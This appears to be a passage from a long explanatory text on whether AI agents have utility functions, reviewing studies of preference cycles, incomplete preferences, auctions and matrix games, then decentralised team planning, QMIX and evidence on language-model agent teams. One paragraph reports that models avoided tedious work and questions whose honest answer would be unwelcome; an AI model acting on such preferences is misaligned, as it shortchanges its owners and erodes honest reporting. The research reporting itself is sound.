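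The choice of 4 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying all of Ana's numbers by 10, or adding 7 to each, would describe the same preferences. The theorem therefore does not justify adding her points to Ben's, and anyone who picks 14:00 because it has the highest total is also assuming something about how their scales compare. The theorem also does not require the agent to store or calculate any numbers. For choices among a finite list of outcomes that are certain, completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee that such numbers exist, but the numbers then express only a ranking.

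### A cycle of choices

Suppose Ana's assistant chooses between the same pairs of slots many times. It picks 11:00 over 14:00 in 70% of trials, 14:00 over 9:00 in 70%, and 9:00 over 11:00 in 60%. If we count its usual choice as its preference, a utility function would need u(11:00) > u(14:00) > u(9:00) > u(11:00), which is impossible. Such a cycle can also cost the owner money, as Buchanan and Foster (2026) note in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. A counterparty can charge a little for each swap until the agent is back where it started.

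Random error doesn't explain this pattern. In the usual model of noisy choice, each option i has a fixed score θᵢ, and the agent picks i over j when θᵢ + εᵢ > θⱼ + εⱼ, where the ε terms are independent noise from one distribution. The frequency pᵢⱼ with which the agent picks i over j must then satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, meaning that if pᵢⱼ and pⱼₖ are both at least 1/2, then pᵢₖ ≥ max(pᵢⱼ, pⱼₖ). The assistant should therefore pick 11:00 over 9:00 at least 70% of the time, but it does so 40% of the time.

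Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model may instead switch between several consistent rankings. This would account for the assistant's choices exactly if it used the ranking 11:00, 14:00, 9:00 in 40% of trials, 14:00, 9:00, 11:00 in 30%, and 9:00, 11:00, 14:00 in the other 30%. The three frequencies would then be 70%, 70% and 60%. Each ranking has a utility function, though the assistant as a whole does not. A mixture of rankings couldn't produce 70% for all three steps of the cycle, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of them, so the frequencies can't add up to more than 200%.

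One study tested seven open-weight models on every pair from four lists of 50 items, with several wordings and both orders of presentation. In nearly all cases, a single noisy ranking could not explain a model's choices, and it still failed when wording and order were held fixed. In one moral dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

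The mixture of rankings often predicted unseen choices better, but its components are not necessarily competing values. Describing how OLMo 3 7B compared the populations of US cities took the equivalent of nearly five rankings, even though those comparisons have right answers. Confusion about facts can evidently look like several different views. Gemma 4 31B's choices took only one ranking to describe for the moral dilemmas and about three for judging jokes.

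### Missing comparisons

An agent can also lack a utility function because it neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. A small bonus can distinguish this from indifference. If Ana were indifferent between 9:00 and 14:00, a free coffee at 9:00 should make her prefer 9:00. If she can't weigh a missed dentist's appointment against a minor errand, she still won't have a preference when the coffee is added.

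Economists can represent such incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions instead of one. The agent prefers L to M only if every function in the set does:

L ≽ M exactly when E[u(L)] ≥ E[u(M)] for every u in the set.

Suppose one function values 9:00 at 1 and another values it at 3.5, while both value 14:00 at 3 and 11:00 at 4. Then 11:00 beats both alternatives, but neither 9:00 nor 14:00 beats the other. Adding 0.2 for the coffee doesn't change this, because the two functions still rank 9:00 and 14:00 in opposite orders. The other axioms, with a suitable form of continuity, guarantee that such a set of functions exists. But an analyst can no longer predict a single choice, only identify those the agent has no reason to reject.

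Experiments that force a choice between A and B can't distinguish an agent that is indifferent from one that can't compare the options, because both may split their answers evenly. An agent that habitually picks the first option will also seem to have a clear preference until the experimenter swaps the order.

### Which utility function?

Even if an agent is perfectly consistent, an analyst still has to decide which utility function to write down. For example, a travel assistant's owner may want a quiet room at a fair price, while the instructions ask for the cheapest hotel within two kilometres. The underlying model was trained with rewards for answers that human raters liked, and the assistant's actual bookings might best fit a function that also favours hotels with well-written descriptions.

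| Candidate | Classical results that need it |
|---|---|
| The owner's interests | Claims that an outcome is efficient or fair to the people involved, and proofs that a company cannot do better with another strategy |
| The written instructions | Distributed problem solving, which assumes that agents pursue the goals their designer gave them |
| The training reward | Results about what learning agents converge to, where the reward is the Rᵢ of the stochastic game |
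| The function that best fits its choices | Forecasts of what other agents will do, including equilibrium predictions, teaching an opponent, and planning patrols against an attacker |

Rosenschein and Zlotkin rarely had to separate these candidates for an agent's utility function, because in the programs they had in mind, at least the instructions and the function that best fit the agent's behavior coincided. A second-price auction needs two of the candidates, the owner's profit and the best-fitting function. Truthful bidding is proven to be best for the owner's profit, but the item goes to the bidder who values it most only if the agents actually bid truthfully.

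Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, show how far the candidates for an agent's utility function can diverge. They gave four models simplified medical cases and asked separately for the probability that the patient was ill and for a decision: ill, not ill, or defer. From these answers they estimated how bad missed cases, false alarms and deferrals would have to be, relative to each other, to best explain the decisions. For example, leaving deferral aside, a doctor who diagnoses an illness whenever its probability exceeds 10% acts as if a missed case were nine times as bad as a false alarm.

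When asked directly, the models reported costs that explained only 24% to 58% of their decisions. The fitted costs explained 61% to 82%, but they had an advantage because they were fitted to those same decisions. When the prompt specified the cost of each error, the fitted costs usually moved in the right direction but often fell short or overshot. Even for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, they moved the wrong way in one of eight settings. Merely including a probability in the prompt also changed the fitted costs. An owner therefore can't learn how an agent will trade off errors by asking it, or reliably set that trade-off in the prompt.

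### Fitting utilities to choices

The best-known case for utility functions in language models comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs, in both orders. They then gave each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ², and fitted these to the choices with the formula

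P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better as models grew more capable. Cycles became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. The value that models placed on a lottery also came closer to the expected value of its prizes, which is the property that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem delivers.

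In a further test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest picked the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. This is well short of maximisation, but the utilities had been fitted to pairwise choices rather than open answers.

The low rate of cycles is compatible with the results of Chawla and colleagues. A list that runs from receiving $10 to an asteroid impact contains many easy comparisons, and cycles are more likely among options of similar appeal. The formula above also lets noise differ between outcomes, so it can fit some violations of strong stochastic transitivity, but it can't produce a cycle of majority choices like the assistant's.

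Critics in 2025 focused on the format of the questions and answers. Mazeika and colleagues had inferred that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared countries again, using two rating scales. A four-point scale that forced a preference produced a hierarchy of countries, but a five-point scale with a neutral option gave much more uniform scores. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values that models expressed in short answers and in long ones. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared answers to general moral questions with choices in specific scenarios and, according to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), found substantial divergence. The 2026 paper also reports that Rozen and colleagues found that apparent consistency depended strongly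 on how researchers elicited the values.

Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They translated the questions into seven languages, reworded them, changed the labels and embedded them in software logs, and the fitted utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed highly correlated across these changes. As *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) recounts, they also argued that when swapping the options reverses the answer, the model is usually close to indifferent, so averaging the two orders gives the right result. This is a reasonable defence against changes of wording, but it doesn't address the objection about the neutral option, because all the rewordings still forced a choice, and a model that regards lives as equal can't express that in a single answer of A or B.

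### Newer measurements

A utility function that fits one list of choices may predict the next list poorly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore varied the options. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes from Mazeika, ordered from least to most desirable, and had models compare each version with 30 unrelated statements. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of cases met this standard, meaning that the rate at which the model chose the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time.

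The measure is strict, because one small dip among six steps counts as a failure. If steps failed independently, a score of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of single steps went the right way. Position on the ladder also predicted unseen choices well. These models strongly tend to favour better options, which is less than a utility function but far from random. Letting GPT-5.4 reason first raised its score from 41% to 59%. Larger models did not consistently score higher, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 74% with reasoning.

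In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable relationship between capability and consistent choices. They had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, so that each choice had at least some consequence. When the tasks were questions from Quora, more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences (a correlation of −0.67). For professional tasks, the trend largely disappeared once they excluded models that strongly favoured one position on the page. The two papers measure different things, since a model can have few cycles among fixed options and still respond unevenly when one option improves.

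Some of the preferences that Wang and colleagues found would worry an owner, and no owner would put them into the instructions. The models avoided tedious work and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things equal, they would choose such a question in only about one comparison in seven.

Buchanan and Foster tested separate conditions of rational choice on twelve models, using pairs of investments described by expected return and risk. No model preferred an investment that was worse on both counts. The transitivity index ranged from 0.857 to 1, with most models near the top. But the models did badly on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different condition from the independence axiom above. It requires that adding a clearly inferior third option leave the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other unchanged. The models scored between 0.12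 and 0.92. A hotel's agent might exploit this weakness by listing an overpriced room next to the one it wants to sell. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, so agents that deliberate may do better.

An assistant that buys things also needs an estimate of its user's utility. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models descriptions of users and asked in two ways for dollar valuations. Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay at most $450 for flight X and $480 for flight Y, and the tickets cost $300 and $350. X then leaves the user $150 better off and Y $130. If the model is asked how much Y's price would have to change to make the two flights equally good, it should answer that the price must fall by $20.

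Each model's answers were often inconsistent with each other. Ford and colleagues fitted the single set of valuations closest to all of a model's answers, and the remaining error was about 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments. For hotels it was 19% to 45%, although differences in the design make the three hard to compare. In 2% to 12.5% of the comparisons, depending on the model, the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers. People also give inconsistent valuations, and the experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether the models were less consistent than the users they were meant to represent.

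*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) should concern mechanism designers most. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities for seven models and predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the entry written for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Entries written under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons.

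A mechanism works by attaching consequences to actions, but here the consequences that a model ranked highly had no measurable effect. Payments might still work in an auction, because a bid is easier to adjust than writing quality, and an agent told to maximise profit has an instruction that links the payment to its task. The result does suggest that the agent would respond mainly because of that instruction. Designers who want agents to respond to a fine or a bonus should make sure that the agents' owners have instructed them to take it into account.

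### Auctions and matrix games

Auctions allow a more precise comparison with theory because the experimenter sets the payoffs. In a second-price auction, the best bid doesn't depend on what rivals bid, so departures from it are easy to spot. In *Learning from Synthetic Laboratory*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 auctions with bidders based on GPT-4 models. Like people, these bidders came closer to the theoretical prediction in formats where the right strategy is obvious, such as an auction in which the price rises in steps and bidders only decide when to drop out. Changing the language or currency of the prompts made little difference, but explaining how to reason about changing one's own bid brought behaviour much closer to theory. That explanation didn't change the payoffs, so some of the departures came from faulty reasoning rather than a different utility function.

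A matrix game is a one-round game whose payoffs fit in a table, and researchers often have agents play it repeatedly. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest and badly in some that require coordination. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it defected from then on if its partner defected once. In another game, which resembles Ana and Ben's without the 14:00 slot, both players want to agree but each prefers a different option. When its partner alternated between the two options, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so they coordinated only half the time. It adapted better when the prompt asked it to predict its partner's move before choosing its own.

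GPT-4 is an old model, and later ones may play better. But *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* found that models drifted towards defection when trained on payoffs, which brought them closer to the classical prediction for selfish players. This suggests that, whatever the model's age, training on payoffs shapes an agent's habits, whereas stating them in a prompt gives it instructions.

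### Methods that need less

If an agent's utility is merely unknown, a Bayesian game may be enough. *Scientific Approaches and Techniques for Negotiation* (Gerding, van Bragt and La Poutré, 2000) explains that game theorists list a limited number of opponent types, each with its own preferences and beliefs, and give each type a probability. Suppose Ana's assistant can make one final offer. Ben's assistant will certainly accept 14:00, which is worth 3 to Ana, but will accept 11:00, which is worth 4, only if Ben is the flexible type. Offering 11:00 is better on average if the probability of that type exceeds 3/4. The method still requires every type to have a utility function, and all players must know the probabilities and know that the others know them. It can't guarantee the outcome of any one encounter, and if the probabilities are wrong, even the average may be poor.

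Robust mechanism design does not rely on those probabilities. The designer looks for rules that work whatever the participants believe about one another, or that do as well as possible in the worst case. The second-price auction is a standard example. The designer may have to accept a lower return for this protection. If a hotel knows that a traveller's valuation of a room is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $200, its best price is $100, which sells half the time and earns $50 on average. If it knows only that the valuation is at least $20, the most it can guarantee itself is $20. The designer must still assume what kind of thing the participants care about, usually their own profit.

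No-regret learning asks nothing about the other agents' utilities. After T rounds, an agent's regret is the difference between what the best single action would have earned and what the agent did earn:

Regret(T) = maxₐ Σₜ u(a, bₜ) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ),

where aₜ is the agent's action in round t and bₜ is what the others did. A no-regret algorithm makes Regret(T)/T shrink towards zero against any sequence of opponents' actions. One simple method gradually shifts probability towards actions that would have done well. With K actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, it keeps expected regret below √(T ln K / 2), or about 23 points over 1,000 rounds with three actions.

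The agent needs many rounds and a score for each result, so its owner must still supply a utility function for the owner's side. This version of the method also needs to know what the rejected actions would have earned. Its guarantee is limited because the regret formula assumes the other agents would have acted the same way whatever the agent did. If a travel assistant accepts every price and the hotel's agent responds by charging more, the assistant may have little regret at those prices, even though haggling early on would have kept them down. When all agents learn this way, their average behaviour approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser kind of equilibrium that can include results that are bad for everyone.

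Quantal response keeps the utility function but allows for mistakes. An agent chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ_b exp(λU(b)),

where U is expected utility and λ measures precision. At λ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as λ grows it approaches perfect maximisation. With λ = 1, an agent picks an option worth 4 over one worth 3 about 73% of the time. In a quantal response equilibrium, each agent also allows for the others' mistakes.

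Language models choose their next token by a formula of the same form, and Buchanan and Foster used this to read utilities directly from the internal scores of open-weight models. A simple trade-off between return and risk accounted for at least 88% of the variation in those scores. But the formula doesn't predict a single definite choice, as best response does, and researchers have to estimate λ from data. It also implies strong stochastic transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so it can't describe the assistant whose preferences form a cycle or a buyer swayed by an overpriced room.

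Ana's and Ben's assistants could agree on a slot using only each person's ranking of the options. *Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences* (Hazon, Erlich and colleagues, 2024) studies a protocol in which two parties take turns proposing an outcome. Nobody may propose the same outcome twice, and if the parties reject all but one, they must accept the last. Suppose Ana's assistant proposes 11:00. That is Ben's worst slot, so his assistant refuses and proposes 9:00, which is Ana's worst. Her assistant refuses, and 14:00 remains. With three options, each side can turn down one, so each can avoid its worst slot without knowing the other's ranking. More generally, each party can rule out roughly the bottom half of its list.

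If the parties know each other's rankings, rational play leads to a single predictable outcome, and no other outcome is better for both. In a study with 150 participants, people tended to reach this outcome even though they often departed from the equilibrium strategy. An automated agent that followed the strategy did significantly better than the human negotiators. Hazon and colleagues still assume that the list of outcomes is fixed, that each party ranks all of them without ties or cycles, and that both sides prefer any agreement to none.

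The protocol also ignores how strongly each person prefers a time. If 14:00 were worth only 1.1 points to each person, the rankings would be the same and the assistants would still choose it, for a total of 2.2 instead of the 5 available at 9:00 or 11:00. That loss seems acceptable for two assistants with different owners and no agreed scale, because the protocol doesn't need a reliable way to compare utilities between people or to know anyone's true utilities.

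### What would settle the question

No experiment described here tests whether one utility function explains an agent's behaviour when wording, stakes and opponents all vary. A researcher could run such a test on a particular assistant, keeping its instructions and tools in place because Yamin and colleagues found that even a small addition to the prompt can change the fitted function.

The researcher would first fit utilities to choices that the assistant has to act on, then use them to predict its behaviour in formats not used in the fit, such as questions with a neutral option, prices in dollars and open-ended tasks. The researcher would also test whether the same trade-offs hold when mistakes have serious consequences.

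Varying the partner takes more care, because a rational agent should change its strategy when its partner changes. With utilities of 4, 3 and 1, Ana's assistant ought to hold out for 11:00 against a partner that is likely to give way and settle for 14:00 against one that never does. The three numbers are a good candidate for the assistant's utility function if they predict both decisions, but they only redescribe what it did if the researcher has to revise them for every new partner.

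The fitted utilities should be tested against the written instructions as predictors of the assistant's choices. If "protect Ana's important appointments" predicts those choices as well as the fitted utilities do, other companies could anticipate the assistant's behaviour from a published policy, without measuring its preferences. If the fitted utilities predict better, Ana's company would need to find out what the assistant is pursuing besides her instructions, and to repeat the measurement whenever the company changes the underlying model.

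## Does a team with one owner need a central coordinator?

Suppose one firm employs both Ana and Ben, owns both assistants and cares only about total disruption. Neither assistant has a reason to lie or to hold out for its own user. They can still fail to agree on a slot, because each sees only one calendar. The firm could appoint a coordinator that sees both calendars, let the assistants exchange messages as peers, or give the job to one agent.

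### What each assistant can't see

In a simple case, there are only two slots, 11:00 and 14:00. Each person is busy in exactly one of them, and either slot is equally likely, regardless of the other person's calendar. The meeting is worth 4 points to the firm, minus 3 for each person who has to move something. If the assistants write down different slots, the firm gets 0.

A coordinator that sees both calendars scores 4 when Ana and Ben are both free at once, which is half the time. Otherwise one of them has to move something and the score is 1, so the average is 2.5.

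If the assistants can't communicate, they do best by each writing down their own user's free slot. They match half the time and score 4, and otherwise score nothing, so the average is 2. A fixed rule such as "always 11:00" guarantees a meeting but averages only 1. The firm loses half a point per meeting, a fifth of what was available, because each assistant sees only part of the state.

The assistants can match the coordinator's score with one short message. Ana's assistant announces her free slot, and both assistants write it down. They score 4 if Ben is free then too and 1 if he isn't. No one directs the assistants at run time, but the firm has to decide in advance whose free slot to use. If each assistant wrote down the other user's free slot, their average score would fall back to 2.

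### The decentralised decision process

The standard model for such teams is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It resembles the stochastic game, except that all the agents share one reward and none of them has to see the whole state. In 2002 Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, defined the two-agent version with these parts:

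- S is a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state.
- A₁ and A₂ are the two agents' sets of actions.
- P(s, a₁, a₂, s′) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the agents take actions a₁ and a₂.
- R(s, a₁, a₂, s′) is the reward to the team.
- Ω₁ and Ω₂ are the observations that each agent can receive. In the meeting example, an observation is the content of one calendar.
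- O(s, a₁, a₂, s′, o₁, o₂) is the probability that the agents observe o₁ and o₂ after that move.
- T is the number of steps.
- K is a target, which turns the search for a good plan into a yes-or-no question.

A local policy gives an agent's action for every sequence of observations it might have received. The question is whether some pair of local policies achieves an expected total reward of at least K. If the agents' observations together always determine the state, as the two calendars do, the model is a Dec-MDP.

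Bernstein and colleagues compared the difficulty of this question with that of planning for a single controller. The results in the table assume that T is smaller than the number of states.

| Who acts, and on what information | Model | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One controller that sees the whole state | MDP | P-complete |
| One controller that sees part of the state | POMDP | PSPACE-complete |
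| Two or more agents that see the whole state only between them | Dec-MDP | NEXP-complete |
| Two or more agents that may not see the whole state even between them | Dec-POMDP | NEXP-complete |

P contains the problems a computer can solve in time polynomial in the size of the problem. PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. NEXP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP differ, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the decentralised problems in general. If NEXP also differs from EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, as most theorists believe, the worst cases take more than exponential time.

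The number of possible plans shows some of the difficulty. With two actions, two observations and three steps, an agent can have seven different histories, including the empty one. That allows 2⁷ = 128 local policies for each agent and 16,384 pairs. With five steps, there are 31 histories and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs. A controller that sees everything also has many policies to choose from, but it can work backwards from the last step and solve each state separately. The two agents' planner can't do this, because whether Ana's assistant should write 14:00 after seeing her calendar depends on what Ben's assistant would do after each calendar it might see.

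The proof uses this dependence in a puzzle about covering a huge board with tiles so that neighbouring tiles fit. Each agent privately receives one position on the board and must name the tile that belongs there. If the positions are the same or adjacent, the answers must be consistent. The agents can be sure of passing only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole board, so planning for them is at least as hard as solving the puzzle.

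The planning problem in the theorem is hard because the agents will later act on different information. It is hard even for a central planner that writes both policies before the system runs, so the theorem is not an argument for central planning. If the agents could share every observation at every step with no penalty, the Dec-MDP would become an ordinary MDP. They could share by reporting to a coordinator or by messaging one another, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. It also concerns optimal plans in the worst case, so it doesn't show how well a reasonable plan does on an ordinary task.

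### How much coordination earlier teams needed

The complexity result soon led researchers to look for easier cases. *Transition-Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, by Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, proposes one in which no agent's actions affect the outcome of another's. Two robots that clean separate floors are an example, even if their owner cares about the state of the whole building.

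Lesser and Corkill (2014) argue in *Challenges for Multi-Agent Coordination Theory Based on Empirical Observations* that many teams are more loosely connected than the description of their problem suggests. They describe one line of work in which researchers first computed a plan that assumed every agent always knew every other agent's state, which would have required a message at every step. Many of these messages turned out to be unnecessary, and the agents could drop many more by making statistical guesses about what the others were probably doing, which made the plan only slightly worse.

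Some teams did better with less coordination. In work on distributed traffic lights, neighbouring lights kept reacting to outdated information because they were all changing at once. Performance improved when each light made smaller or less frequent changes. In another case, agents that deliberately delayed their messages solved problems faster and put less load on the network. Lesser and Corkill suggest that slower updates give small groups of agents time to form partial solutions that agree with one another, but they admit that no formal theory explains this.

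They also report that simple strategies work well when agents have very little to do, when they have far too much, or when their behaviour varies widely. Elaborate coordination is worthwhile when the load is moderate and agents are predictable enough for a plan to stay valid. Most wrong decisions did no severe harm, and teams could usually fix a problem when it arose instead of planning for every contingency. One successful method changed the amount of centralisation as it ran, giving an agent control over a larger or smaller group depending on which partial solutions conflicted.

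These are the impressions of two researchers with decades of experience, drawn largely from their own group's systems, and they predate language-model agents. Even so, they suggest that the owner has options other than a permanent coordinator or none at all.

### Training together, acting apart

An owner can also do the central work before deployment. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the agents learn in a simulator or laboratory, where the training program has access to the true state and every agent's observations. Once trained, each agent acts only on its own observations.

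The training program has to learn how good each joint action is, and joint actions multiply quickly. Ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million of them. Value decomposition avoids searching that list by building the team's value out of one value per agent. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a widely used version called QMIX:

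1. Each agent has a neural network that takes in its own history and gives a value Qₐ for each action open to it.
2. A mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into one number for the team, Q_tot. The weights of this network depend on the true state.
3. After each step, training compares Q_tot with the reward plus the discounted value of the best next joint action, then adjusts all the networks together to reduce the squared difference.
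4. At deployment the owner removes the mixing network, and each agent takes the action with its highest Qₐ.

The last step works only if the agents' individual best actions add up to the team's best joint action. QMIX ensures this with a monotonicity condition:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qₐ ≥ 0 for every agent a.

In QMIX, raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value, so each agent can maximise its own value, Qₐ, without knowing what the others are doing. QMIX guarantees this by forbidding negative weights in the mixing network, which combines the agents' values into the team's value. An earlier method added the agents' values, which also meets the condition but can represent far fewer situations. In battles in the computer game StarCraft II, where each agent controlled one unit and saw only its surroundings, QMIX beat both the earlier method and agents that learned independently.

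Some team tasks don't meet the condition. Suppose two warehouse robots each choose between lifting one end of a crate, waiting and recharging. The team earns 4 if both lift, but if only one does, the crate falls and the team loses 12.

| | Lift | Wait | Recharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 4 | −12 | −12 |
| Wait | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Recharge | −12 | 0 | 0 |

If the first robot's value for lifting is higher than its value for waiting, monotonicity requires lifting to be at least as good as waiting in every column. But lifting is better in the first column and worse in the other two. Ranking waiting above lifting fails for the same reason, so QMIX can't represent this table. If every cell counts equally, its best fit by squared error is −8.8 in the five cells where at least one robot lifts and 0 in the other four. The robots then never lift, although the training program had access to every payoff.

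*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with the same table, except that the best cell is worth 8. Its arithmetic is off. It gives a fit with −12 in the best cell, for a total squared error of 400, but a fit with 8 there and −6 in every other cell has an error of only 288 and leads to the right action. The failure it describes does occur, but only when the best cell is worth less, such as the 4 above.

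Their remedy gives the best joint action more weight in the fit. If every other cell of the robots' table has a weight of 0.1, the closest fit becomes 4 for lifting together and −6 everywhere else, and the robots lift. Finding the best joint action is often infeasible, so the practical version gives full weight to any joint action that the current fit undervalues. With this change, agents solved a predator-prey task on which QMIX had failed. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) studies a version that drops the constraint and lets the mixing network learn any combination. Such a network can represent the robots' table, but it no longer guarantees that the agents' individual best choices form the best joint action, and the paper adds two extensions to deal with the consequences.

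All these versions require somebody to define one reward for the whole team, collect every agent's observations during training, and have the right to change every agent's network. Separate owners could agree to this, but they would then be acting as one designer. The agents also learn alongside particular teammates, so an owner who replaces one agent may have to retrain the team.

Central training doesn't replace communication at run time either. However long the firm trains Ana's and Ben's assistants, they can't average more than 2 if neither finds out anything about the other's calendar. By contrast, most language-model agents can talk freely but haven't trained together.

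### Teams and single agents on equal terms

Before choosing a coordinator, an owner should ask whether the task needs a team. Comparisons often favour teams because teams use more tokens. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes research that attributes most of teams' apparent advantage to this extra compute, with some important exceptions. *ToMAS* (2026) reviews several earlier comparisons and concludes that the simpler method generally wins when cost and compute are equal. On one set of software repair tasks, a fixed pipeline with no agents was among the best open-source systems.

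Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, tested this by varying only the model and the way the agents were organised, while keeping the prompts, tools and compute budget the same. The study covers 260 configurations across six benchmarks, five architectures and three families of language models. The most reliable predictor of whether a team would help was how well a single agent did on the same benchmark. Once a single agent's performance passed a certain level, extra agents were unlikely to improve the result.

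VentureBeat's *Research shows more agents isn't a reliable path to better enterprise AI* puts this threshold at about 45% accuracy. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, two benchmarks of software and command-line work, the threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of the configurations Kim and colleagues used for validation.

Such a threshold might exist because a stronger single agent leaves a team fewer failures to correct and more successes to undo. Suppose a team completes 30% of the tasks that a single agent would fail and fails 20% of those it would complete. If the single agent succeeds 40% of the time, the team gains 18 percentage points and loses 8, ending up at 50%. If the single agent succeeds 80% of the time, the team gains 6 points and loses 16, ending up at 70%. The gains and losses cancel when the single agent succeeds 60% of the time.

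Kim and colleagues found a second effect, which they call baseline-scaled error amplification. Roughly, how much damage errors do when they multiply inside a team depends on how well one agent performs alone. The effect remained significant under a stricter statistical test, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.030).

The fitted model picked the best architecture in 87% of held-out configurations, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in results. An owner can therefore use it to choose a design, but not to forecast reliably how much that design will improve results. Kim and colleagues describe the threshold as a practical rule for selection, not a universal principle.

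The kind of task matters as well as its difficulty. According to VentureBeat, teamwork improved performance by 80.9% on Finance Agent, a benchmark that Xin Liu, a co-author of the study, cited as an example of work that divides naturally into parallel parts. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that paired coding agents lost nearly half their capability when they had to share the work. Diyi Yang, the senior author of that research, blames poor social intelligence rather than poor coding. Another possible reason is that software is unusually hard to divide, as Yan's example of the billing program suggested.

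### Peers with a shared notebook

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for teams without a coordinator. It compares a team of agents that had no assigned roles and shared their results through a common directory with the same number of agents working separately, whose best attempt counted.

On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, a team of communicating agents matched about four times as many independent agents, and the advantage grew with team size. Teams reliably solved one task that no single agent could. In a packing puzzle, four communicating agents scored 0.922, compared with 0.893 for the best of four independent agents and 0.894 for the previous record. In another test, the goal was to write the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with a required accuracy. The team's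 program was 1,957 bytes, the best human solution was 2,461, and the best independent agent's was 3,160.

These results fit the threshold that Kim and colleagues found. The teams in the ARC-AGI-3 comparison solved at most 8% of the tasks, so a single agent left plenty of room for improvement. The other two tasks have no pass mark, and one agent's discovery gives the others a better starting point.

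The tasks also gave the agents clear feedback. An agent that reads about a smaller program can run it and measure its size, so it doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the note. Park and colleagues warn that independent agents may do better when compute is limited or progress is hard to measure. Reading other agents' notes uses compute, and without a reliable score, a persuasive mistake can mislead the whole group.

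Anthropic's finding that agents do worse as long-lived peers is compatible with this, because an agent that reads a shared directory doesn't need to work out what its peers want or will do next. But Park and colleagues compared communication with isolation and didn't test a team with a coordinator, so their experiment can't show that peers do better than such a team.

### What goes wrong inside teams

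In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sort failures into 14 types in three groups: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. Misalignment here means that agents lose track of, misread or ignore one another's roles, knowledge or intentions. The paper's final collection contains 1,642 annotated records of runs from seven popular frameworks.

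Misalignment between agents caused about 32% of the failures in the final version, less than the 37% that La Malfa and colleagues cited. Even 32% may overstate the share that comes from working in a team, because one of the six failure types in this group, a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions, can also happen to an agent working alone.

The figure is a share of failures, not a failure rate, so an owner can't use it to judge whether a single agent would have succeeded more often. Better coordination could eliminate at most that share, about a third of the recorded failures in these systems, and a coordinator wouldn't eliminate all of those. *ToMAS* points out that agents often fail to combine what they know even after exchanging messages. For example, Ana's assistant might say that she is free at 14:00, and Ben's might read the message and still write down 11:00.

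How a team is organised seems to influence how it fails. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three examples from a forecasting experiment on prediction-market questions. When agents criticised one another's forecasts, a correct minority gave way to the majority. When agents worked in a sequence, the later ones didn't check whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the last one stated a confident probability. Agents that had to reach a consensus drifted towards the midpoint of their opinions.

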